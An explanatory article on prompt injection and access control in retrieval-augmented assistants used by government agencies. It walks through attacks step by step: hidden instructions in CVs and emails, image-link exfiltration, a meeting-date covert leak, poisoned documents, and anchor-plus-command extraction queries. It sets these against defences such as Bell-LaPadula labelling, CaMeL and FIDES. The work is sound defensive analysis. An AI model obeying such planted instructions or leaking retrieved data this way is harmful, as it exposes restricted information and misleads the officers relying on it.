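# Prompt injection and access control in retrieval-augmented generation systems used by government agencies

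## How an agency's document assistant works and where it can be attacked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes its appeal to two weaknesses of language models, which have no information beyond their training data and can produce fluent answers that are wrong. Government agencies have more practical reasons to use it. Their case files and internal reports are mostly absent from any public model's training data, and an officer who needs one paragraph of a long manual would rather ask for it than search for it.

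The arrangement creates two security problems. Text in the collection reaches the model, so anyone who writes that text can try to steer the answers. When the text works as an instruction, the attack is called prompt injection. The collection's contents also reach whoever asks a question, so the system needs access control to limit each person to the documents they may read.

### From document to answer

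*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from document to answer into six stages. This section uses eight steps to make it easier to see who controls what. Suppose an officer wants to know how much the agency pays for a hotel night.

Ingestion happens long before a user asks a question. Software copies documents from shared drives, case systems, mailboxes or websites into the knowledge base, which consists of the documents the system searches and their search index. Agency staff choose the sources, but job applicants, contractors and members of the public write much of what an agency files. An attacker at this stage only needs to get a document accepted. The harmful passage can sit in a part of the file that human readers don't see, a technique that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as injection hiding. Documents can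 also lose their permissions during ingestion. Each document has an access control list (ACL) of the people and groups who may read it, and a connector that copies the text does not copy the ACL unless a developer has built it to do so.

The software next splits each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as units. The developer sets their size, and Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off between large chunks, which obscure the point, and small ones, which break up the meaning. Outsiders usually cannot control how documents are split, but they can keep an instruction short enough to fit inside one chunk. NIST cites machine-optimised triggers that persist through chunking and filtering. Chunking also separates text from its markings. A chunk from page nine of a document marked Secret only on page one has no label unless the software attaches one.

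An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The model often comes from an outside supplier, and a tampered one could favour an attacker's passages when a chosen cue appears. The embeddings also need protection. Mu and colleagues describe embedding inversion, in which an attacker who obtains the embeddings reconstructs the original text.

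The index stores the embeddings with the chunks and, ideally, each chunk's label and ACL. Database administrators control it, and anyone who steals their credentials gets access to everything in it. The security practitioner Carlay, in *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, warns that an index with weaker permissions than its source is a less well-governed copy of the agency's most sensitive content. Carlay considers write access as important as read access, because anyone who can insert or relabel chunks can change what everyone else sees.

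Only now does the officer's question matter. The system embeds it in the same way and searches for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and c that of a chunk, and the score reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. The system keeps the few highest-scoring chunks, and a second model, the reranker, may reorder them more precisely. The score doesn't measure whether a chunk is true, who wrote it, or whether the user is allowed to read it. A developer has to add the permission check, either before the search ranks results (pre-filtering) or after (post-filtering). An attacker with a document in the index can word it to resemble the questions officers are likely to ask.

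Application code then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one answer. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the officer's question and the retrieved chunks, all in one run of text with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. The developer writes the template for this text, but attackers may have supplied some of what is inserted into it.

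During generation, the model writes its answer from that context. The model's developer controls its training, while the agency or its supplier chooses the model and its settings. The model has no clearance and cannot reliably tell from the text what the reader is allowed to see, so a forbidden chunk in the context may well appear in the answer.

In the last step, the application displays the answer in a way its developer controls. An output filter may check the answer before it reaches the screen. If the application renders formatted text, the answer can include an image address, and the officer's browser may fetch the image without a click. An attacker who gets the model to write private text into that address can then read the text in a server log. A route that carries data out of the system like this is called an exfiltration channel, and NIST lists image rendering as a feature that attackers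 may exploit to create one.

Research covers these steps unevenly. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 attack papers by the first point at which each attack acts. In 42, the attacker plants content before retrieval. Five manipulate the retrieval itself, 16 extract knowledge, and one works chiefly through the retrieved context. Of 56 defence papers, only four chiefly protect the knowledge base. The sorting somewhat exaggerates this contrast, because a planted document often does its damage later, at generation. The counts also depend on expert selection, which cut 552 eligible works to 132 before three late additions. They reflect researchers' interests and do not measure how often attackers target agencies.

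### Who runs the retrieval

Some agencies build and run the pipeline themselves. They choose the chunk size, host the index and write the code that queries it, so they can enforce whatever permission rule they like and are responsible for any they omit. Carlay, drawing on work with public-sector clients, repeatedly finds that officers log in to the assistant individually, but the assistant queries the database through a single service account with broad read access. In one demonstration, Carlay's team ran two queries side by side from the application. Both succeeded, although neither carried any information about who had asked. Without that information, a database cannot apply per-person rules. This is one practitioner's experience and does not show how many agencies have the same flaw.

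Other agencies buy an assistant whose supplier runs the retrieval, often inside an office suite that already holds their mail and files. Shared platforms such as the US military's GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to a very large workforce, are probably closer to this arrangement than to an in-house system. The agency controls its source documents, their ACLs and some administrative settings. The supplier controls chunking, ranking, context assembly and answer rendering, and the agency may be unable to inspect any of these steps.

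NIST observes that several organisations commonly share the work of collecting data, training a model, deploying it and building applications on it. Which problems an agency can fix itself depends on how that work is divided. The agency has to fix oversharing, meaning permissions wider than anyone intended, because the supplier's search will apply an ACL even when it is wrong. Only the supplier can patch a flaw in how the product renders images, though the agency may be able to switch the feature off.

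### Direct and indirect prompt injection

NIST classifies attackers partly by what they can access. An attacker with query access can send questions to the system, while one with resource control can change documents or web pages that the model will process when it runs.

Direct prompt injection requires query access, because the user types instructions that make the model break the application's rules. For example, a developer may have limited an assistant to travel policy. If an officer asks it to ignore that limit and write a limerick about the canteen, and it does, the injection has worked.

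Indirect prompt injection requires resource control, which means the attacker can place instructions in a document, email or web page that the model will read and follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate never logs in to anything, and the recruiter gets a worthless score. NIST notes that the ordinary user is in many cases the one harmed.

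Some attacks on a RAG system involve no injection, so filters that look for instructions will miss them. A forged memo with the wrong hotel rate contains no instructions, yet the assistant may repeat the rate. An officer may also use an ordinary request to get a file that the index should have withheld.

For an agency, these attacks mostly aim at extraction or poisoning. An extraction attack tries to recover the contents of the knowledge base through the system's answers. Xu and colleagues distinguish attempts to recover a record chosen in advance from attempts to recover as much unknown material as possible. The second kind needs many questions, and checking each question separately may not detect it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes documents so that the system answers wrongly or follows the attacker's instructions. Mu and colleagues explain that a poisoned text must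 resemble the target question closely enough for the search to return it, and must also lead the model to favor it over what the model learned in training. NIST's survey of attack types and that of Xu and colleagues both add a third aim, making the system unavailable. Staff would notice an outage fairly quickly, but they can base a decision on a plausible wrong answer without noticing the error.

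### Four attackers

An outsider who submits a document might be answering a tender, appealing a benefits decision or commenting on a draft rule. This person controls the text of one file but cannot question the assistant or see its answers. Inserting false content is therefore easier than extracting data, which requires an exfiltration channel or an officer who unwittingly passes on the assistant's answer.

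A user without the right clearance can log in and see every answer the assistant gives them, but may be unable to alter documents. This user attacks with plain questions, reworded questions, long series of questions, or direct injections, nearly always to extract restricted information. If the system removes forbidden documents before ranking, and the underlying permissions are correct, clever wording can recover from the retrieved chunks only text the user could have opened anyway.

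An insider with permission to edit documents is more troublesome. They can poison the knowledge base from a trusted account and in the agency's house style, so a check for odd-looking text is unlikely to catch the planted text. Many such insiders can also query the assistant, which lets them test whether a planted passage comes up and revise it until it does. An insider who can also change labels can make a restricted file readable without attacking the model. Honest mistakes can also lead to false answers, as when someone leaves an obsolete draft in the wrong folder.

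An attacker who uses email needs the least access of all. If an assistant indexes mailboxes, a message enters the knowledge base on delivery, without anyone having to file it. The assistant then processes the message with the recipient's permissions, which may be far wider than the sender's. NIST describes how a malicious message could make a model built into an email program forward private mail to the attacker or send similar messages to everyone in the recipient's contact list.

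### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

American agencies classify national security information under Executive Order 13526, available as *Classified National Security Information* (2009) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. The order sets three levels according to the harm an official would expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some material also belongs to a restricted category, such as a special access programme, open to only a small number of people. A document's security label consists of its level and any such categories.

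A person's clearance is the highest level, with any categories, to which that person may have access. Clearance alone is not enough to open a document. Under the order, a reader needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. An earlier order, *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995), distinguishes two ideas that are easy to merge in software: "need for access", which concerns a level, and need-to-know, which concerns specific information and must be determined by someone who already lawfully holds it. A retrieval system cannot make that determination, but it can look up a record that someone has made it, usually the ACL.

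Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Personnel and tax records are typical examples. Under the rules in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), an authorised holder may disclose CUI only for a lawful government purpose and within any limits on dissemination that the agency has applied. Restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document counts as re-use, which is a form of handling, so the rules also cover an assistant's summary of a personnel file.

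Classified information raises the same difficulty. People who extract or summarise it must carry its markings forward into the new document, a practice known in the United States as derivative classification. An assistant's answer is such a summary, so somebody has to decide its label. The obvious rule of using the highest label among the retrieved chunks can set the label too low, because agencies may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. The labels in the source documents may also be wrong, and any errors carry over into the index. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, cites 49 million derivative decisions for 2017 and says that ISOO has published no government-wide total since, because the agencies' data were so poor.

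Britain has three classification tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, set out in HM Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy*, updated in August 2024. Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?* dates the removal of Confidential to 2014, when three tiers replaced six. OFFICIAL covers the great majority of public-sector information, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Government Classification Scheme*, so the tier is little help in deciding who should read a given file. Extra markings provide some of that information. The nearest parallel to CUI is OFFICIAL–SENSITIVE, which ONR's *NISR 2003 Classification Policy*, an older document from the nuclear regulator, treats as a subset of OFFICIAL with additional measures to reinforce need-to-know. An index that holds both countries' documents needs a rule for levels without a counterpart. In the United States,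 foreign documents keep their original markings or receive a US classification that gives at least equivalent protection.

### Six documents and three officers

*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a compact way to build such rules into a retrieval system using NATO's levels. Every user has exactly one clearance, every document has exactly one level, and roles determine which documents a user may open within that level. The paper reports no test of this design. An agency with restricted categories would need to make one addition to it.

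A hypothetical US ports agency has an assistant that searches six documents at three classification levels, the lowest of which is unclassified. One document belongs to a restricted category with the invented name LANTERN. Among the agency's employees, Ames works in personnel and helps schedule inspections, Brandt analyses smuggling and handles pier security, and Cole works with informants. The example is simplified in that one index covers all three levels, whereas agencies run separate networks for classified material.

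| Document | Security label | Ames (Confidential) | Brandt (Secret) | Cole (Secret, LANTERN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 Travel manual | Unclassified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D2 Staff grievance file | Unclassified (CUI) | Yes | No: ACL | No: ACL |
| D3 Inspection timetable | Confidential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D4 Smuggling assessment | Secret | No: level | Yes | Yes |
| D5 Pier security survey | Secret | No: level | Yes | No: ACL |
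| D6 Informant reports | Secret, LANTERN | No: level | No: category | Yes |

Seven of the eighteen pairings of officer and document are improper. An index with no permission check allows all seven. Checking only the level still allows four, including Brandt's access to the informant reports. Checking both level and category still allows three, because Brandt and Cole can read the grievance file and Cole can read the pier survey. Blocking those three requires the ACL, but the ACL should not be the only check. If a clerk accidentally opens D5 to all staff, the level check still keeps Ames from reading it. Cole, who is cleared to Secret, can then read it, because only the ACL blocked that access.

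The attackers fit into the same table. Ames, who asks the assistant about informants, is the user without the right clearance. Brandt is the insider, who could put a false route into Cole's answers if allowed to edit the smuggling assessment. A shipping company that sends in a correction to the inspection timetable is the outsider who submits a document. A stranger who emails Cole has no clearance, but if the assistant follows an instruction in the email while working for Cole, it can fetch D6 and every permission check will pass.

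## What theory says about instructions, permissions and secrets

The stranger's email to Cole gets past the permission checks because they test only what Cole may read, and Cole may read D6. No check covers where the request came from or where the answer will go. Computer scientists were working on both problems by the early 1970s, mostly for the American military, and much of what an agency can guarantee about a document assistant still depends on their results. A language model adds another difficulty because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of input.

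### Instructions and data

Web applications had a similar problem with SQL, the language in which software queries databases. If an application pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the application sends the query with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

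In December 2025 David C argued that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that mechanism separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the retrieved text as data, or run a detector over it. In David C's view, these methods only make attacks less likely to succeed, because they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

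This argument is about how current models work and does not prove that no future model could do better. David C writes only that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. An agency approving a system today still has to plan for the models available now.

He advises limiting the damage. Developers and the officials responsible for the risk should know that some of it will remain whatever they buy, and should distrust any product marketed as stopping prompt injection. He recommends marking data as data, but considers blocking known bad phrases a weak defense because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Logs should cover the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed calls may reveal them. He emphasizes design most. If a model can call a tool, the designer should ask what an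 attacker could do with direct access to that tool, and should constrain its use with ordinary code that gives the same result every time. Where an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

David C also describes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. With the stranger's email in the context, Cole's assistant would lose access to D6, and the attack would fail. But Cole would also be unable to ask the assistant a reasonable question, whether the stranger's story matches the informant reports.

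### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's staff gave its compiler, a program that translates source code, a licence to write files in a protected directory so that it could record statistics about its use there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had a valid licence, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

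Hardy could not blame any particular line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. Users who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the destination, so a user who had none for the billing file could not send output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different, and formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks.

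An assistant that searches through one powerful service account, the arrangement Carlay keeps finding, is a confused deputy like the one at Tymshare. When Ames asks about informants, the database checks only the permissions of the service account, which may read everything. The old remedy of running each search with the authority of the person who asked works here. Cole's case is harder because the search properly runs with Cole's authority even though the stranger's words prompted it. At Tymshare, a programmer could establish that the file name came from the user, but a language model processes Cole's words and the stranger's together before it produces a search request. The request carries no reliable record of whose words prompted it.

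### A check the model cannot perform

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out its answer, the reference monitor. This is a component that compares every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, device or other program with a list of what that user or program may do. It has to meet three requirements:

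- nobody can tamper with it
- it runs on every access, without exception
- it is small enough for analysts to test completely.

The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system that several teams had already broken into. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user. The system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

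A language model does worse on all three counts. Attackers can tamper with it by submitting a document, because the text it reads helps determine its behaviour. If the model decides whether Ames may see a chunk, the chunk is already in its context, so the access happens before the check. A large model also has billions of parameters, and nobody can test its response to every possible text. The check on whether Ames may see Secret material therefore belongs in ordinary code between the model and the index, not in the system prompt. That code should take the user's identity from the login and never from the conversation.

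The panel was more hopeful about query systems, which let people ask questions of a database but not write programs. It thought one could be secure even on the machines of 1972 if the check was part of the query system, covered every reference to the data, and was built by people the Air Force could trust. A plain RAG assistant fits that description fairly well if its model receives only chunks that have passed the check. An assistant that can also run code and send mail is closer to the general programming systems that the panel thought could not be secured with the technology of the day.

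Two of the panel's warnings apply to retrieval-augmented systems. The reference monitor depends on positive identification of every user, which the shared service account removes. The panel also doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system. Anderson observed that when such a team fails, the owners have learned only that the system's security is unknown. Likewise, if an agency's testers spend a week trying to get past a prompt filter and fail, the agency still doesn't know whether the filter is secure.

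### The Bell-LaPadula rules

A reference monitor needs a policy to enforce. For classified documents, the standard choice is the model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives a compact version.

It rests on a way of comparing security labels. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories:

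a dominates b if level(a) ≥ level(b) and categories(a) ⊇ categories(b)

Cole's clearance (Secret, LANTERN) dominates the label of every document in the ports agency's index. Brandt's clearance (Secret, with no category) dominates every label except D6's. Some labels can't be compared. A Top Secret clearance without LANTERN has a higher level than D6's label but lacks its category, so neither dominates the other, and a Top Secret officer outside the programme cannot read the informant reports. Each new category doubles the number of possible labels, though agencies need few of them. Sandhu cites a scheme based on military practice that uses 21 of the 1,024 labels allowed by its four levels and eight categories.

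Bell-LaPadula has two mandatory rules, which ordinary users cannot change. A program may read a document only if the program's label dominates the document's ("no read up"), and may write to a document only if the document's label dominates the program's ("no write down"). Both rules apply in addition to the ACL, which a document's owner can usually change.

The rule on writing exists because an ACL does not control copies. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick can copy the file and give Harry access to the copy. He might do this unknowingly if the text editor he got from Harry contains hidden code that makes the copy. "No write down" blocks this when Tom and Dick are working at Secret and Harry has no clearance, because anything the editor writes while running at Secret must be at least Secret, and Harry cannot open it.

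Sandhu applies this rule to programs but not to people. An officer cleared to Secret may write an unclassified memo because the agency trusts the officer to leave the secrets out. The agency cannot trust a program in the same way if it might contain somebody else's instructions, as a model might after reading a stranger's email. An officer who needs software to write something unclassified first logs in at the unclassified level. With an assistant, the equivalent is to open a new conversation in which it can retrieve only unclassified chunks.

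### Two rules for a retrieval system

"No read up" and the ACL together give the retrieval rule. The system may pass chunk c to the model on behalf of user u only if

clearance(u) dominates label(c), and u is on ACL(c)

"No write down" gives the labelling rule. The model has read everything in the context, so its answer must carry a label that dominates every chunk there. To avoid overclassifying, the system should choose the least label that does so:

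label(answer) = (highest level in the context, all categories in the context)

If an officer's clearance dominates the label of each chunk, it also dominates the chunks' combined label, so officers can always read the answers to their own questions.

The labelling rule counts every chunk, even those the model seems to have ignored, because nobody can reliably tell which ones affected the answer's wording. It should also count the question. If Cole asks whether a particular informant knows a particular ship's captain, the question may be as secret as the answer.

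Suppose all three officers ask which pier smugglers are likely to use next week, and D3 to D6 all match the question.

| Officer | Retrieved | Label of the answer | Who may read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | D3 | Confidential | Ames, Brandt, Cole |
| Brandt | D3, D4, D5 | Secret | Brandt |
| Cole | D3, D4, D6 | Secret, LANTERN | Cole |

Brandt's answer needs its own ACL as well as a label, and that ACL should contain only the people who appear on the ACL of every source. Cole's clearance dominates Secret, so if the answer carries only that label and Brandt saves it in a shared folder, Cole can read a summary of the pier security survey, whose ACL excludes Cole. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction: if A, B and C may read one item and B, C and D another, only B and C may read text derived from both.

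The rules also cover the stranger who emailed Cole. Once a chunk of D6 is in the context, a reply to the stranger would be a write from Secret, LANTERN to somebody with no clearance, so the software should refuse to send it. The same rules would block the image address that carries private text to an outsider's server, but only if the developers treat loading an image as a write. Software that checks only outgoing mail would let it through.

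### When the answer goes to somebody else

Systems usually check the permissions of the person using them. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues argue in *Position*, a Microsoft paper from September 2025, that this is the wrong person to check, or at least not the only one. In their example, an email assistant searches Alice's mailbox for useful background whenever it drafts a reply.

Bob, who cannot read any of Alice's data, emails her to ask which day she could meet. He includes hidden text instructing her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and suggest that day of the month. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it treats Bob's whole email as part of her request. It searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and drafts a friendly note suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, which reveals the figure to Bob.

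The attack gets past human review, and an output filter would have little to detect, since the draft contains no revenue figure and no suspicious link. The request itself isn't clearly malicious either. Alice's manager might ask for the same number in an email, and the only difference would be who was asking. The day of the month can encode only a whole number from 1 to 31, or about five bits of information, but three such exchanges could distinguish almost 30,000 values, and a longer reply could carry far more than a date.

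Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system should give the model only items that everyone involved in the interaction has permission to read. For a reply to Bob, that means items both Alice and Bob may read. If Bob copies in Charlie, Charlie must have permission too, and in a shared document, so must everyone who can open it. The revenue figure then never enters the context, so the model can't leak it in disguised form. The rule's great strength is that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack or working out a sentence's hidden meaning.

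In the ports agency, Cole could normally draw on D1, D3, D4 and D6. When Cole drafts a message to Brandt, the rule removes D6. If Ames is copied, the rule also removes D4, leaving D1 and D3, the travel manual and the inspection timetable. That seems about right for a message that Ames will read. The rule is more awkward for a reply to a shipping company, because the assistant could use only what the company may read, which might be nothing beyond its own letter.

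The paper makes an exception when a person reviews the draft: the assistant may use an item that the recipient cannot read if Alice explicitly agrees. A message telling her that a reply about a meeting draws on the Project X accounts would probably make her suspicious the first time. After fifty similar messages she may just click yes, and Costa and colleagues warn of this kind of fatigue. Even without this fatigue, an agency would have to limit the exception to recipients who are only missing from an ACL, because consent could never replace the comparison of labels. Cole lawfully holds the informant reports and may be able to decide that a colleague needs to know something in them, but Cole cannot give Brandt a clearance.

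The same principle applies to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model further on an organisation's own documents. A fine-tuned model can reveal information from those documents, so Bhatt and colleagues would give access only to people who may read all of them. Microsoft uses a version of this rule in Copilot Tuning, which lets customers train models on their own files. In an agency with many compartments, hardly anyone would be allowed to use a model trained on everything.

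### CaMeL and FIDES

Permission checks at retrieval determine what enters the context. Information-flow control tracks the data afterwards, so that software can also limit what the assistant does with it. Two designs from 2025 apply it to AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a calendar.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has a model write a plan from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, a separate policy layer checks each tool call based on where its data came from. A retrieved document can therefore supply values to the plan but cannot add steps to it. According to the same paper, some features of Python make a program hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information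 flows.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data, one listing who may read it and the other recording whether it comes from a trusted source. When the model reads something, the conversation takes on the stricter labels. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this tracking as lattice-based access control, the family that includes Bell-LaPadula. Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two policies. The first allows an action with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced it, and the second allows data to be sent only to people who may read it.

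On its own, this would make an assistant nearly useless, because reading a single outside email would block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in named variables. The main model sees only the name and can pass the contents to a tool without reading them. If the text has to be read, a second model with no tools reads it and puts its result in another variable. Sometimes the main model needs a fact from the text to continue, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The second model can then be limited to answering yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to pass instructions to the main model.

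The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With the checks on, and after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, no injection succeeded against any agent design. However, the researchers had labelled every data field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works when data is labelled correctly, but the test didn't examine whether an agency would label its own data correctly.

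The checks also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. In the banking tasks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% without the checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. In the messaging tasks, the ordinary agent fell from 93.3% to 20%, and FIDES completed 47.6%. Many of the failures were intended, because the task was to read a file and do whatever it said. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, which handled the variables more reliably. Both models date from 2024, so the completion rates are probably out of date. A better model would not remove the intended refusals, because they come from the policy.

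Bhatt and colleagues object that CaMeL does not stop the meeting-date attack. They are right that protecting the plan is not enough, because "Read Bob's email, search for background, draft a reply" is a legitimate plan that Bob does not need to change. He only has to influence what the search looks for and what the draft contains. They add that an attacker can defeat CaMeL's policies by disguising the data. This objection is convincing for policies that inspect a message's wording, but less so for policies that track where the data came from. If the revenue figure's label carries over to the draft, the draft cannot be sent to Bob, whether the figure appears as "$7 million" or is disguised as "7 May".

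The objection does apply to FIDES in one arrangement. By default, FIDES checks policies only before tool calls, on the assumption that a response shown to the user is harmless. If the assistant shows Alice a draft and she presses send herself, no tool call occurs, so FIDES checks nothing. According to the paper, a developer can move the check earlier. An agency that lets staff paste answers into their own mail would have to do that or make the mail program read the answer's label.

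### Where the guarantees stop

All these rules assume that the labels and ACLs are correct. If a clerk labels the informant reports as plain Secret, Brandt passes the label check, and only the ACL prevents access. If the ACL is also wrong, the system will release the reports and log the access as authorised. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that ACLs can be incorrect and that they change as people join and leave. Costa and colleagues had to use an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, though someone might have shared it more widely. They also consider treating an untrusted document as trusted once it has passed an injection detector, which would bring back the uncertainty their design was meant to remove.

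Documents that are each labelled correctly can reveal more sensitive information when combined, which is known as the aggregation problem. Suppose the ports agency indexes several hundred unclassified travel claims, each recording that one officer spent one night in one town. A list of every trip by the officers who handle informants might reveal where the informants live. The labelling rule marks this list Unclassified, when the right label may be Secret. Officials may classify such a compilation, but someone has to notice it first. Checking every combination in advance is impractical because an index of only 1,000 chunks contains about eight trillion different sets of five. Retrieval makes the problem worse because it is designed to gather related passages from scattered files.

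Agencies can partly protect against combinations that somebody has already identified. Sandhu describes the Chinese Wall policy, which consultancies use to prevent conflicts of interest. A consultant may start with any bank's files, but after opening one bank's files may not open another's. An agency could apply the same rule to two sensitive sets of records, so that an officer who has seen the duty roster can no longer search the travel claims. The system would have to keep a record of what each person has retrieved over months, and two officers could still share what they found.

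Bell-LaPadula doesn't deal with covert channels, which carry information through something that nobody designed for communication. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program fills up the computer's memory and then releases it, while an unclassified program watches how much is free. Sandhu reports that such channels can carry several million bits a second if nobody limits them. A document assistant has slower ones. Ames can learn that three documents exist from a message that three results were withheld, and may also learn something from an answer that takes longer than usual.

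FIDES has a similar limit by design. It guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data does not flow directly into a place where an outsider can see it, but it does not hide the choices the assistant makes because of that data. If the assistant decides whether to book a patrol boat based on the informant reports, anyone who can see the bookings learns one bit of information about them. A stricter standard, non-interference, would also prevent this, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, since it would more or less forbid an assistant to do anything visible after reading anything secret. The one-bit answers from the second model need similar care, because twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million.

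Labels also tend to rise. If one chunk in ten is Secret and an answer uses five chunks at random, about 41% of answers will be Secret. Real searches don't choose chunks at random, but labels still rise. An answer to Cole about hotel rates becomes Secret, LANTERN if the search returns a stray passage from D6 alongside the travel manual. If Cole saves that answer to the index, it will raise the label of every later answer that draws on it. The system could search again at a lower level, or a person with the authority to downgrade could review the text. Costa and colleagues point to research on a third option, which finds the part of the context that shaped an answer and generates the answer again from that part alone, under that part's lower label.

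None of these rules concerns whether a document is true. Bell-LaPadula even allows poisoning, because its secrecy rules let information move freely to higher classifications. An unclassified email may enter a Secret conversation, and in the basic version an unclassified program may write to a Secret file it can't read. Kenneth Biba proposed the reverse rule to protect integrity, so that text from less trusted sources may not flow into more trusted documents. FIDES applies this rule with its trusted and untrusted labels. Applied strictly, the labels would keep the stranger's email from affecting anything important, but they would also do this to every tender, appeal and public comment that the agency is obliged to read.

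An integrity label records who could have written a text, which can help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the text is accurate. The FIDES paper corrected the benchmark's scores partly by no longer counting an attack as successful if it changed the wording of an answer without altering the agent's actions or leaking data. That is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but if an assistant's only product is an answer, the harm would come from the wording. If Brandt may edit the smuggling assessment and inserts a false route, the document is still Secret and still from a trusted author. The assistant may retrieve it for Cole and label the answer correctly, and Cole will send the patrol to the wrong pier.

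## Experiments on extracting documents from a knowledge base

Once a chunk has passed the permission checks and entered the context, only the model's behaviour and any output filter limit how much of it the user sees. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much a determined user can extract. Nearly all used a single pool of documents that every user may search, so an agency has to interpret their figures with care.

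### The two parts of an attack

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes most extraction attacks as a series of queries that each combine an anchor with a command. The anchor, such as the name of a disease, steers the search toward one region of the collection. The command tells the model to reproduce whatever the search returned. The command usually stays the same throughout the attack, but the attacker changes the anchor with each query to retrieve new chunks.

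The search itself helps the attacker. Unless the developer has set a minimum similarity, it returns the closest chunks it has, however poor the match, so even a careless anchor fetches something. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 chunks and each query returns five of them at random. The expected share seen after n queries is

share seen = 1 − (1 − 5/1,000)ⁿ

On that assumption, 139 queries cover half the collection and about 460 cover 90%. Real queries cover less because similar anchors keep fetching the same chunks. Much of the research since 2024 has focused on avoiding these repeats.

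All of this requires an account on the system. An outsider would need an exfiltration channel, such as an image link or an email.

### From random anchors to guided ones

The first attacks used random anchors. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker who knew nothing about a collection could extract text from it by using random passages from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

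In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 230 old trivia-style questions as anchors to extract text from 1,165 Wikipedia articles, all too recent for the tested models to have learned in training. They scored the copying with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text's wording appears in the same order in another. On a scale of 0 to 100, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 80, the largest 90, and one Qwen model 99. Training a model to follow instructions makes it useful as an assistant but also makes it follow the attacker's command, and this training raised the score by about 66 points on average.

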